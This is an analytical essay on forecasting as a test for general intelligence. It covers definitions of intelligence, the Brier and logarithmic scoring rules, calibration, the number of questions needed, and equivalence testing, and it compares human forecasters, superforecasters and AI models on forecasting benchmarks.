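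IQ scores fall short as a measure of general intelligence because developers can build a program that solves IQ puzzles and little else, and because the puzzles may have been in a model's training data. Total reward doesn't show whether the one who earned it foresaw the outcome. A child who waits for a second marshmallow ends up with more, whether or not the child predicted that, while judging by immediate reward would favour the child who grabs the first one. It is also unclear how to compare a reward's value to a person with its value to a machine. Learning efficiency falls short too because, as Chen notes, children often learn faster than adults without being more intelligent. Learning speed also varies within a subject. One student may learn the first 90% quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and finishes fast.

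Prediction does better on these criteria. Predictions are fairly easy to check, accuracy in a realistic test should carry over to similar situations outside it, and prediction helps explain how an agent chooses between actions. But Chen doesn't think prediction is enough for intelligence. Two people may both predict rain, while only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence were just prediction, they would be equally intelligent, and a weather forecasting system would be intelligent too.

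Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis therefore defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. Suppose two people expect a good olive harvest. One waits to buy oil until the price falls. The other reserves the olive presses cheaply and rents them out at harvest time for a large profit. Chen counts the second person as more intelligent, even though both made the same forecast.

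The example also shows that gainability is hard to measure. Reserving the presses takes money, so a mediocre forecaster with savings may gain more than a brilliant one without any. A fair test would have to give everyone the same resources. Chen also allows that someone who predicts inaccurately can still be highly intelligent if they are good at thinking of things to do. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with a definition that requires accurate prediction.

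Chen's argument that today's AI agents are not intelligent is less convincing. It rests partly on the claim that they lack "spontaneous" prediction, the slower kind in which people imagine what might happen and revise their expectations as evidence arrives. But all eight models in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave far lower odds that the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate once they could search for recent evidence.

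### Can a good forecaster lack general intelligence?

Weather models are the clearest case of predicting well without general intelligence. A good one predicts tomorrow's rain far better than a person looking at the sky, but it can't help with an election or a broken boiler. Statistical systems that estimate insurance claims or loan defaults are just as narrow, and so are some of the systems that developers now build for forecasting contests.

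A standard can exclude these systems by requiring breadth. If the questions cover politics, sport, science, finance and weather, a weather model will fail. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with Prophet Arena, which draws its questions from prediction markets across many subjects. The results cover 1,367 events, divided into 72,136 yes-or-no propositions. The paper treats forecasting as a way to study several parts of intelligence at once, namely reasoning, calibration and the aggregation of evidence.

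Aggregating evidence is a different skill from gathering it. In Prophet Arena, a single search agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o finds the news reports, and every model receives the same file. Yang and colleagues designed it this way so that differences in searching would not obscure differences in reasoning. As a result, a model could top their table without being able to find evidence itself. Even when a test includes the search, a single score mixes the two skills. A system might do well because it is excellent at research and passable at weighing what it finds, or the reverse.

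There is a serious argument that broad forecasting skill would come close to being enough for general intelligence if the system also found its own evidence. Anyone with a sufficiently good predictor could turn it into an agent by using it to predict the outcome of each possible action, then choosing the action with the best predicted outcome. AIXI essentially works this way.

Forecasting tests, however, cover events that the forecast doesn't affect. A manager deciding whether to drop a supplier needs a forecast for each option, but only the forecast for the chosen option can be scored. Even AIXI, as Leike and Hutter explain, learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but generally not the value of other actions. Someone also has to think of the possible actions and decide which results are worth having, and an excellent record on questions about interest rates and elections is no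 evidence of either ability.

Another argument for sufficiency is that developers first train language models to predict the next word, and the models acquire a wide range of abilities from this narrow task. Yang and colleagues suggest that the ability to predict events could develop from predicting words. But this is evidence about how a system can acquire general abilities, and it doesn't establish that a system with a high forecasting score has them.

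### Can a general intelligence be a poor forecaster?

If AGI means abilities about as broad as a person's, it cannot require skill at forecasting world events. Most people forecast these events poorly, and far worse than superforecasters do, yet they hold down jobs, bring up children and learn languages. Someone who never reads the news might answer 50% to every question about GDP, and nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence.

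One reply is that people predict all the time, even if they don't forecast GDP. Chen describes someone who allows 30 minutes for the walk to school, notices after 20 minutes that they are only halfway, and starts to run. An agent that could not predict the effects of its actions at all could only act at random. Prediction in this sense is very probably necessary for general intelligence, at least in any environment where the agent's actions matter.

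Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, defends a much more specific version of the claim. He proposes twelve requirements that any system with human-level general intelligence must meet together, and he tests them with streams of meaningless signals. At each step, a system receives ten bits and has to predict the next ten. It has learned a sequence when it can reproduce all of it without a mistake. Šprogar says that "prediction alone does not constitute intelligence", and that a system could pass all his tests without being intelligent, particularly if its developers had studied the tests.

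His case for necessity has a logical gap. He says that an unintelligent system meeting all twelve requirements would refute his hypothesis, but it would only show that the requirements are not sufficient, which he already accepts. Refuting necessity would take something generally intelligent that lacks one of them. People may be an example, because his first requirement is that every copy of a system starts from an identical state with no knowledge of its surroundings, and no two newborn babies have identical brains. Even if all twelve requirements are necessary, that wouldn't show that general intelligence requires judging how likely something is, because his systems predict one definite set of bits and never give a probability.

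Everyday judgment is therefore the better candidate for a necessary ability, but it is hard to test because there are no official records of whether people's everyday decisions were right. Chen suggests using simulations, such as one about doing laundry. The examiner controls the weather and the accuracy of the forecast, asks when to hang out the clothes and when to bring them in, and then measures how wet they are. People and AI systems would get the same information, and the outcome would be known quickly. The test would also measure prediction and benefit separately. It wouldn't measure whether a system can find current information, because everything relevant is inside the simulation.

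The other reply is to keep questions about world events but base the pass mark on how ordinary adults score. This is fairer, but half of adults would fail if the mark were set at the median, and one in ten would fail if it were set at the 10th percentile. If many adults do no better than someone who always answers 50%, a system that had read nothing could also pass at the lower mark by answering 50% every time.

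That dilemma matters less if the standard only checks whether a system covers the range of things people can do. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, include undergraduate probability problems in their standard, though plenty of intelligent adults cannot solve them. To include forecasting, the designers of such a standard need to show that people can do it and that it matters for other work, but not that every intelligent person is good at it.

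This leaves a fairly modest case for requiring a minimum level of forecasting ability. A general intelligence needs some ability to anticipate results, and forecasting questions test a small part of that ability. The coin game suggests how demanding the minimum should be, because an error in the game does harm only when it changes which action looks best. Suppose a baker can bake an extra loaf for £1 and sell it for £3. The loaf is worth baking if the chance of selling it is above one in three. If a system put the chance at 50% when it was really 40%, the error would do no harm, but if it was really 10%, the baker would lose an average of 70p on each extra loaf. Researchers could check whether a proposed minimum catches the harmful errors by giving the same systems both forecasting questions and decisions that depend on the answers.

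## How can a probability judgment be scored?

To enforce a minimum level of forecasting ability, examiners need a way to score stated probabilities. A single outcome isn't enough, because it can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

Luck mostly averages out over hundreds of questions. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on 200 unrelated questions. If each event really has a 70% chance, about 140 of them will happen, and the count will be between 127 and 153 about 95% of the time. If only 110 happen, the forecaster was almost certainly too confident.

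The simplest score would count how often a forecaster favoured the correct outcome, but that ignores confidence. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true chance of 60%. If one forecaster says 60% and another says 100%, both favour Yes and are right 60% of the time, although only the first has judged the chance correctly.

### The Brier score

The usual remedy comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by "hedging" or "playing the system". For yes-or-no questions, the modern version is

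Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − x)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the stated probability of Yes, and x is 1 if the answer turns out to be Yes and 0 if it is No. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a perfectly wrong one scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Brier added the squared gaps for Yes and No together, so his own figures are twice as large.)

Suppose the true chance of Yes is q. A forecaster who states p pays (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. The average cost is therefore

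q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term, q(1 − q), comes from the event's uncertainty, and no forecaster can reduce it. The other term, (p − q)², is the added penalty for stating p, and it is zero only when p equals q. The table gives the values for q = 0.7 and includes a score that lacks this property, the average absolute gap between p and x.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Extra cost | Expected absolute gap |
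|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

If forecasts are scored by the absolute gap between the stated probability and the outcome, someone who believes 70% gets the best expected score by stating 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if stating one's real belief is the only way to get the best expected result. The Brier score is strictly proper, so forecasters have a reason to be sincere, but a sincere forecaster with poor beliefs still scores badly.

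A pass mark can bring back the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a test has one question, about an event with a 70% chance of happening, and passing requires a Brier score below 0.05. An honest forecaster would score 0.09 at best and always fail, while one who said 80% would pass 70% of the time. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes a similar effect in the football tournaments run by the mathematics department at York. When he was leading with a few games left, he gave more cautious probabilities than he believed, to protect his lead. He recommends collecting every forecast in advance, which stops forecasters from reacting to their position. Using hundreds of questions also leaves much less to gain from a gamble.

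### How severely to treat confident mistakes

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, so the table shows it with the sign reversed, as a penalty.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
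| 28% | 0.52 | 1.27 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

The rows for 28% and 1% correspond to the question about *Moana*, on which the models gave between 72% and 99% to a box-office total that the film didn't reach. The penalty for the 99% forecast is less than twice the penalty for the 72% forecast under the Brier score, but more than three times as large under the logarithmic score.

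A single forecast of 0% could ruin a system's logarithmic score over thousands of questions if the event happens. MacKay thinks this is sometimes appropriate, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet. Capping the penalty would make the score less harsh, but *AlphaBet* (2026), which covers the training of AI forecasters, includes a proof that a cap makes the score improper. For example, if the penalty stops growing below a probability of 0.1%, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance can expect a better score by saying 0%. The Brier score needs no cap because its penalty is already limited.

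The Brier score, however, barely penalizes errors about rare events. Forecasting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% adds the same penalty, on average, as forecasting 50% when the true chance is 50.9%. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds almost 90 times as much as the second. A tenfold error in the probability of a flood or a reactor fault could change what people should do, which is a strong reason to report the logarithmic score as well for such events. Among forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

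### Calibrated but uninformative

A good Brier score requires both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which statisticians call resolution.

Suppose three people forecast the chance of rain for the same 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. Ana says 30% every day. Ben says 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of those. He says 10% on the other 60, and it rains on 6. Carla says 80% on the same 40 days as Ben and 0% on the other 60.

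Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts can't help anyone decide which day to hold a picnic. Ben is also calibrated, and his forecasts are useful. Carla separates the days as well as Ben does but exaggerates. A common measure of her exaggeration is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_b − y_b|

Examiners sort the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width. For each bin b, n_b is the number of forecasts, p_b is their average and y_b is the share of the forecast events that happened. Carla uses only two bins.

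| Carla's forecast | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain | Gap | Gap × share of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 6 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | | | ECE = 0.14 |

The Brier score combines calibration and resolution. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) shows how, using a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. The score equals the uncertainty of the events, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution. If 30% of days are wet, the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

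| | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.21 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Carla | 0.21 | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.172 | 0.14 |

Carla beats Ana despite being much worse calibrated. Her fault is also easier to fix, since she would match Ben if she learned to say 60% instead of 80% and 10% instead of 0%. Brier found a real case like hers in 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time, but it still rained more often when their forecasts were higher. He suggested they adjust their scale.

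Rankings by calibration and by Brier score also differ in tests of AI systems. In Yang and colleagues' main results for five models and the market price, the market had the largest calibration error, 0.069, but the second-best Brier score. Meta's Llama-4-Scout had a smaller calibration error, 0.060, but the worst Brier score. A standard that set a pass mark for calibration alone would therefore favour the worse forecaster, and it would pass anyone who, like Ana, knew only the base rate.

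Small tests also exaggerate calibration error. Wang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, two models with similar accuracy. Their test had only 287 questions, fewer than 30 for each of ten bins. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who used all the bins equally would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. So Astra's figure is no evidence of miscalibration, though Opus's probably reflects some.

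### Scores from different tests

Brier scores are hard to read because their units are squared probabilities. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A Brier score of 0.25 has a square root of 0.5 and gives an Index of 50. GPT-6 Astra, the best model Wang and colleagues tested, had a Brier score of 0.173, which has a square root of about 0.416 and gives an Index of about 58.4. Astra did as well as someone who gives 58.4% to everything that happens and 41.6% to everything that doesn't. That forecaster leans the right way every time, so the Index is not the percentage of questions Astra got right. An Index of 58.4 also looks closer to 50 than it should, since Astra's squared error was about 31% lower than that of a forecaster who always says 50%.

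Kučinskas and colleagues first described the Index as strictly proper, then withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the Index reduces to the absolute gap between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. With ten independent questions, the best strategy is very close to honest reporting. Examiners have to average the Brier scores before converting them to the Index, because averaging a separate Index for each question would reward exaggeration again.

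No conversion can make scores on different questions comparable. Wang and colleagues also built two sets of questions dated March 2026. In one, 22% of the answers were Yes, and a forecaster who gave every question a 22% probability would have had an Index of 58.4, matching Astra's score on the July questions without knowing anything about any particular event. In the other set, 63% of the answers were Yes, and a forecaster who gave every question a 63% probability would have scored only 51.7. Timing matters too, because an event that is uncertain a week ahead may be nearly settled a few hours before.

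Scoring against a reference forecast helps. Weather researchers use the Brier skill score, which *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) defines as

Skill = 1 − Brier score / [y(1 − y)]

where y is the base rate, the share of events that happen. Someone who always states the base rate scores 0, and a perfect forecaster scores 1. Ben's skill is 1 − 0.15/0.21, or about 0.29. Astra's on the July questions, 62% of which resolved Yes, is about 0.27.

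The correction is only partial. MacKay points out that dividing by the reference also changes how much a given error lowers the skill score. An error that adds 0.01 to the Brier score lowers skill by 0.04 where it rains on half of all days and by 0.11 where it rains on one day in ten. The base rate also may not reflect how easy the questions are. If half of them are near-certain to resolve Yes and half near-certain to resolve No, the base rate is 50%, the same as for a set of coin tosses.

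Using a market price as the reference accounts for how predictable each question looked at the time, but a system can match the reference by copying the price. ForecastBench, a test that adopted the Brier Index as its main measure, adjusts scores for question difficulty. Neither correction is needed when people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time.

### How many questions it takes

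Even on identical questions, the better forecaster can lose. MacKay considers events that each have a 50% chance of happening. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who is off by ten percentage points each time averages a slightly worse 0.26, but still has about a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won York's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

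The comparison is more precise if examiners subtract one forecaster's score from the other's on each question, then average the differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for AI tests in general, because a hard question tends to worsen both scores, so part of the noise cancels out.

The effect of chance on the difference between two forecasts' scores depends on how far apart the forecasts are. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that, for forecasts a and b of an event with true chance q, the standard deviation of the difference in Brier scores is 2|a − b|√(q(1 − q)). If the forecasts are 15 percentage points apart and the event has a 50% chance, the standard deviation is 0.15.

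Suppose examiners want to detect a true gap of 0.01 in average Brier score. They accept a 5% risk of finding a gap where there is none, and they want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the gap if it exists. These two choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so the number of questions is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.01]² = 42² ≈ 1,760

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov get 1,392 because they test for a gap in only one direction. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed. With the same spread, the 287 questions that Wang and colleagues used are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.025, or roughly three points on the Brier Index at Astra's level. But their five leading models were within one and a half points of each other. On the 54 questions with a market price, the gap would have to be about 0.057 to be detected reliably.

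The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. An unexpected war can move oil prices, inflation and interest rates together, so a forecaster who missed it gets a dozen questions wrong for one reason. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) includes linked questions by design. Some ask for forecasts of the same quantity or event at eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, and others ask about combinations of two events. If the score differences for the eight dates had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, examiners would need about 7,900 forecasts to learn as much as from 1,760 independent ones.

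Miller measured the effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions. Running a system several times on each question reduces the randomness in its answers but doesn't solve the problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, warns that counting repeated answers as independent makes results look more certain than they are.

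### Why "no significant difference" isn't a pass

Researchers often say that an AI system has reached parity with people when a statistical test finds no significant difference between them. If a standard used this as its pass rule, a worse system could pass because the test had too few questions to detect the difference. With 20 questions, almost any system would be statistically indistinguishable from a superforecaster.

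Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the same mistake across the life sciences. A non-significant result can mean that the difference is negligible, or that the data are too few or too noisy to reveal it. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that even with more data, no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero unless researchers measure the whole population.

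Examiners can instead test whether any difference is too small to matter. They choose a margin, the largest gap they are willing to ignore. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends fixing it in advance, which also prevents anyone from choosing a margin to suit the result. The test then has to reject both that the system is worse than people by more than the margin and that it is better by more than the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

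Testing whether a system does at least as well as people takes only the first half, called a non-inferiority test. The table uses a margin of 0.01 and the same standard deviation of 0.15. A positive gap means the system's Brier score is worse.

| Questions | Observed gap | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.010 | −0.007 to 0.027 | No | Not shown | Not shown |
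| 2,000 | 0.002 | −0.004 to 0.008 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.002 to 0.006 | Yes, worse | Yes | Yes |
| 2,000 | −0.015 | −0.021 to −0.009 | Yes, better | Not shown | Yes |

The system in the first row would count as reaching parity under the usual rule, although its true gap could easily be 0.02. The system in the last row clearly outperforms people but would fail an equivalence test, so a non-inferiority test suits an AGI standard better.

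If a system is exactly as good as people, a non-inferiority test with this margin needs about 1,390 independent questions for 80% power, and an equivalence test needs about 1,930. If the system is actually worse by 0.005, the non-inferiority test needs about 5,600 questions for the same power, because the system is half as far from the margin.

Repeated attempts weaken any pass rule. If 20 systems are exactly at the margin and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The software in *evalci* corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. A standard could do the same for developers who submit many versions of one system, or it could require a system to pass again on new questions.

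Setting the size of the margin requires a judgment about consequences. Drug researchers treat two products as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio between them lies within 0.80 and 1.25, but Tomek and colleagues say that no universal rule exists. In forecasting, being ten points away from the true chance on every question makes the score 0.01 worse on average. That error may be harmless for a baker deciding whether to make another loaf, but far too large for an insurer pricing rare disasters. The margin also has to be much smaller than the gap between ordinary adults and superforecasters, or a system no better than the average adult could pass a test meant to require a superforecaster's skill.

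## How do people weigh uncertain outcomes, and which people should set the bar?

An AGI standard that compares a system with people has to specify which people, and in what respect the system must match them. Judging uncertain events "as humans do" could mean assigning probabilities as accurately as people do. It could also mean following the same procedure, such as recalling similar cases and adjusting for the differences, or being able to justify a probability with reasons that a competent person would accept.

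A forecaster can have one of these abilities without the other. A formula that counts how often British growth has exceeded 0.6% may be as accurate as an economist without reasoning like one, and a pundit can argue persuasively for forecasts that rarely come true.

### Errors in everyday judgment

The best-known evidence against copying people comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller.

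That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If 5 in 100 women like Linda work as bank tellers, at most 5 in 100 can be feminist bank tellers. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how much Linda resembles each description and report that as a probability. Adding a detail that fits her improves the resemblance even though it can't raise the probability.

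Judging by resemblance also leads to base-rate neglect, in which people pay too little attention to how common something is. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of predicting a child's career from how well the child fits the stereotype of a profession, while ignoring how many people work in it. A bank can make the same mistake by assuming that a business that has just lost its finance director will probably fail. Suppose 20 of the bank's 1,000 business customers will fail this year, and 16 of those 20 have just lost their finance director. If 98 of the 980 healthy firms have lost theirs too, only 16 of the 114 firms without a finance director will fail, or 14%.

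Medical expertise did little to stop doctors from judging two symptoms together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of doctors ranked the typical and untypical symptoms together above the untypical one alone when they could compare the two options directly.

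Forecasters made the error as well. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, averaging 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations, averaging 0.47%. The invasion helped the second group imagine how the break could happen.

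Some critics think the students misread the Linda question. Someone who sees "bank teller" beside "bank teller and feminist" may take the shorter description to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the shorter description. On a nine-point rating scale, the share of students who made the error fell from 82% to 57%, so misreading may explain part of the result. Statistical training also reduced the error, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made it.

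The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects more broadly that people often judge differently in natural conditions than in artificial puzzles. They do better with frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, perhaps because they can more easily see that the first group contains the second. *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010) cites a 1988 experiment in which over 80% of students made the error when judging the probabilities of single events, but only 20% did when judging relative frequencies.

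Charness, Karni and Levin also repeated the Linda question with 361 students in California. Some students earned $4 for the correct answer, and others received $2 whatever they answered. Some worked alone, and others talked it over in pairs or trios before giving their own answers.

| | Error rate with flat fee | Error rate with $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
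| In trios | 26% | 10% |

Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is no serious concern for economics. Their conclusion is harder to accept for forecasting, where most questions are about single events and many people work alone. But their results do suggest that people have no fixed procedure for a system to copy. How well people reason depends on the wording, the reward and whether they work with others, so a standard has to state the conditions under which its human comparison group worked.

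Experts have also done poorly at forecasting real political events. In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professionals for the probabilities of events up to five years ahead, such as a nonviolent end to apartheid or a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015). Tetlock found that "foxes", who combine many small ideas, were less prone to overconfidence than "hedgehogs", who explain politics with one big idea.

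### What better forecasters do

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers then tested whether people could learn to forecast better. From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a forecasting tournament between five university-based teams. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for errors such as overconfidence and base-rate neglect. After the first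 year, the researchers called the 60 best forecasters (about the top 2%) "superforecasters" and put them in five teams of 12.

The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The project used Brier's original scale, so the table halves its scores. The conversion is inexact because some questions had more than two possible answers.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
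|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone barely beat the score of 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. The project required participants to have a bachelor's degree, almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and Mellers, Stone and colleagues report that they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. They are close to the "well-educated adult" in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. A representative sample of adults would probably have done worse.

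Training improved the scores of people working alone by about 8%. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that the benefit lasted, with improvements of 6 to 11% across all four years of the tournament. Working in a team helped more, especially in a question's last week, when members had had time to share their findings.

The superforecasters did far better again. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their accuracy held up two years in a row. If their first-year results had been luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. It is less clear how much of their lead came from talent, because they also had one another as teammates and worked much harder. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and the scoring rewarded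 this effort because it averaged each person's score over the days a question was open. Participants also chose which questions to answer, so the raw averages are only roughly comparable.

Good forecasters tend to start from a base rate. In September 2011, forecasters were asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had occurred in four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as time passed without one. It also helps to split a question into parts. Whether Brent crude will pass $115 a barrel by a given date depends on how far the price is from $115 and how often it moves that much in the time left. Chang and colleagues couldn't tell which parts of the training helped most, so the evidence for any single habit is weaker than the evidence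 for the training as a whole.

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed how 515 people who forecast alone in the tournament updated their forecasts. On average, they made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made 5.1 and changed them by 11 points. Among those working alone, people who made small, frequent changes scored about half a standard deviation better than average, and those who made large, infrequent changes scored about half a standard deviation worse.

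Small updates are probably more a sign of skill than a cause of it. People who made them had more accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with updates 20 to 30% larger, the final scores improved by 0.3%. Frequent updating seems more useful in itself, since people who did it started out no more accurate than others but ended up more accurate.

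### Accuracy or good reasons?

If a standard required a system to follow human procedure, its designers would have to decide whose procedure to use. Copying typical people would reproduce the conjunction fallacy, base-rate neglect and overconfidence. Superforecasters are a better model, but their habits are admired because they go with good forecasting scores. A system that started with a bad forecast and revised it in small steps would share one of those habits but lack the skill. Another system might forecast well using a method no person could follow, such as reading 500 articles afresh every morning.

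There is still a serious case for examining forecasters' reasons. Reliable scores need hundreds of outcomes, and some of the most important questions, such as those about nuclear war, will never have that many. Forecasts about climate change may take decades to resolve. A score on a single question can also be unfair to a sensible forecaster. On 11 December 2011, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which settled the forecasting question about lethal clashes. Trained teams had a Brier score of 0.72 on that question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. Mellers and colleagues treat the killing as an event that could easily not have happened, and anyone who read the best forecasters' reasons would have judged them more kindly.

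Reviewers can also use a forecaster's reasons to spot a bad forecast early. In 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but a commission later found that Iraq had none. Chang and colleagues calculate that about 13% of all countries had such weapons at the time of the invasion, and about 17% of countries in the Middle East. They found no record that the analysts had considered a base rate. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so a sensible estimate would have been well above 17%, but a reviewer could still have noticed before the war that the base rate was missing.

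People can be poor judges of reasons. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments about Linda. One was that she is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles one more than she resembles a bank teller. The second argument is invalid, but 65% of the students found it more convincing. If examiners graded a language model on how convincing its explanations were, they could easily reward a detailed but improbable story. Reasons can also hide the lack of a definite prediction. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, people in power often word predictions vaguely so that nobody can later prove them wrong.

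Some checks on a system's reasoning don't depend on whether it persuades anyone. An examiner can ask for the probability that two countries will suspend relations, then for the probability that one will invade a neighbour and the two will suspend relations, and check that the second isn't higher than the first. The examiner can also ask which base rate the system used and look it up. These checks don't require known outcomes, but they can't replace tests of accuracy, because even a conspiracy theorist's beliefs can be consistent. Where enough outcomes are known, a system should be judged mainly on accuracy, with checks on its reasoning as a supplement for rare or distant events.

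### Which people should the system match?

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a LessWrong post, argues for using the average person as the bar, because a system able to do anything that any person can do would have to match geniuses. One reader replied that everything interesting humanity does depends on abilities most people lack. Another suggested using the median person after a month of training. That suggestion suits forecasting, because even 45 minutes of training helps, and untrained people may score badly simply because they aren't used to stating probabilities.

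ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, gives an idea of how far apart the bars set by the public and by superforecasters would be. In 2024, it collected forecasts from both groups on the same 200 questions. Karger and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.121 for the public's median forecast and 0.096 for the superforecasters', or about 65 and 69 on the Brier Index. A margin of 0.01 in a non-inferiority test would be two fifths of the 0.025 gap between the two Brier scores.

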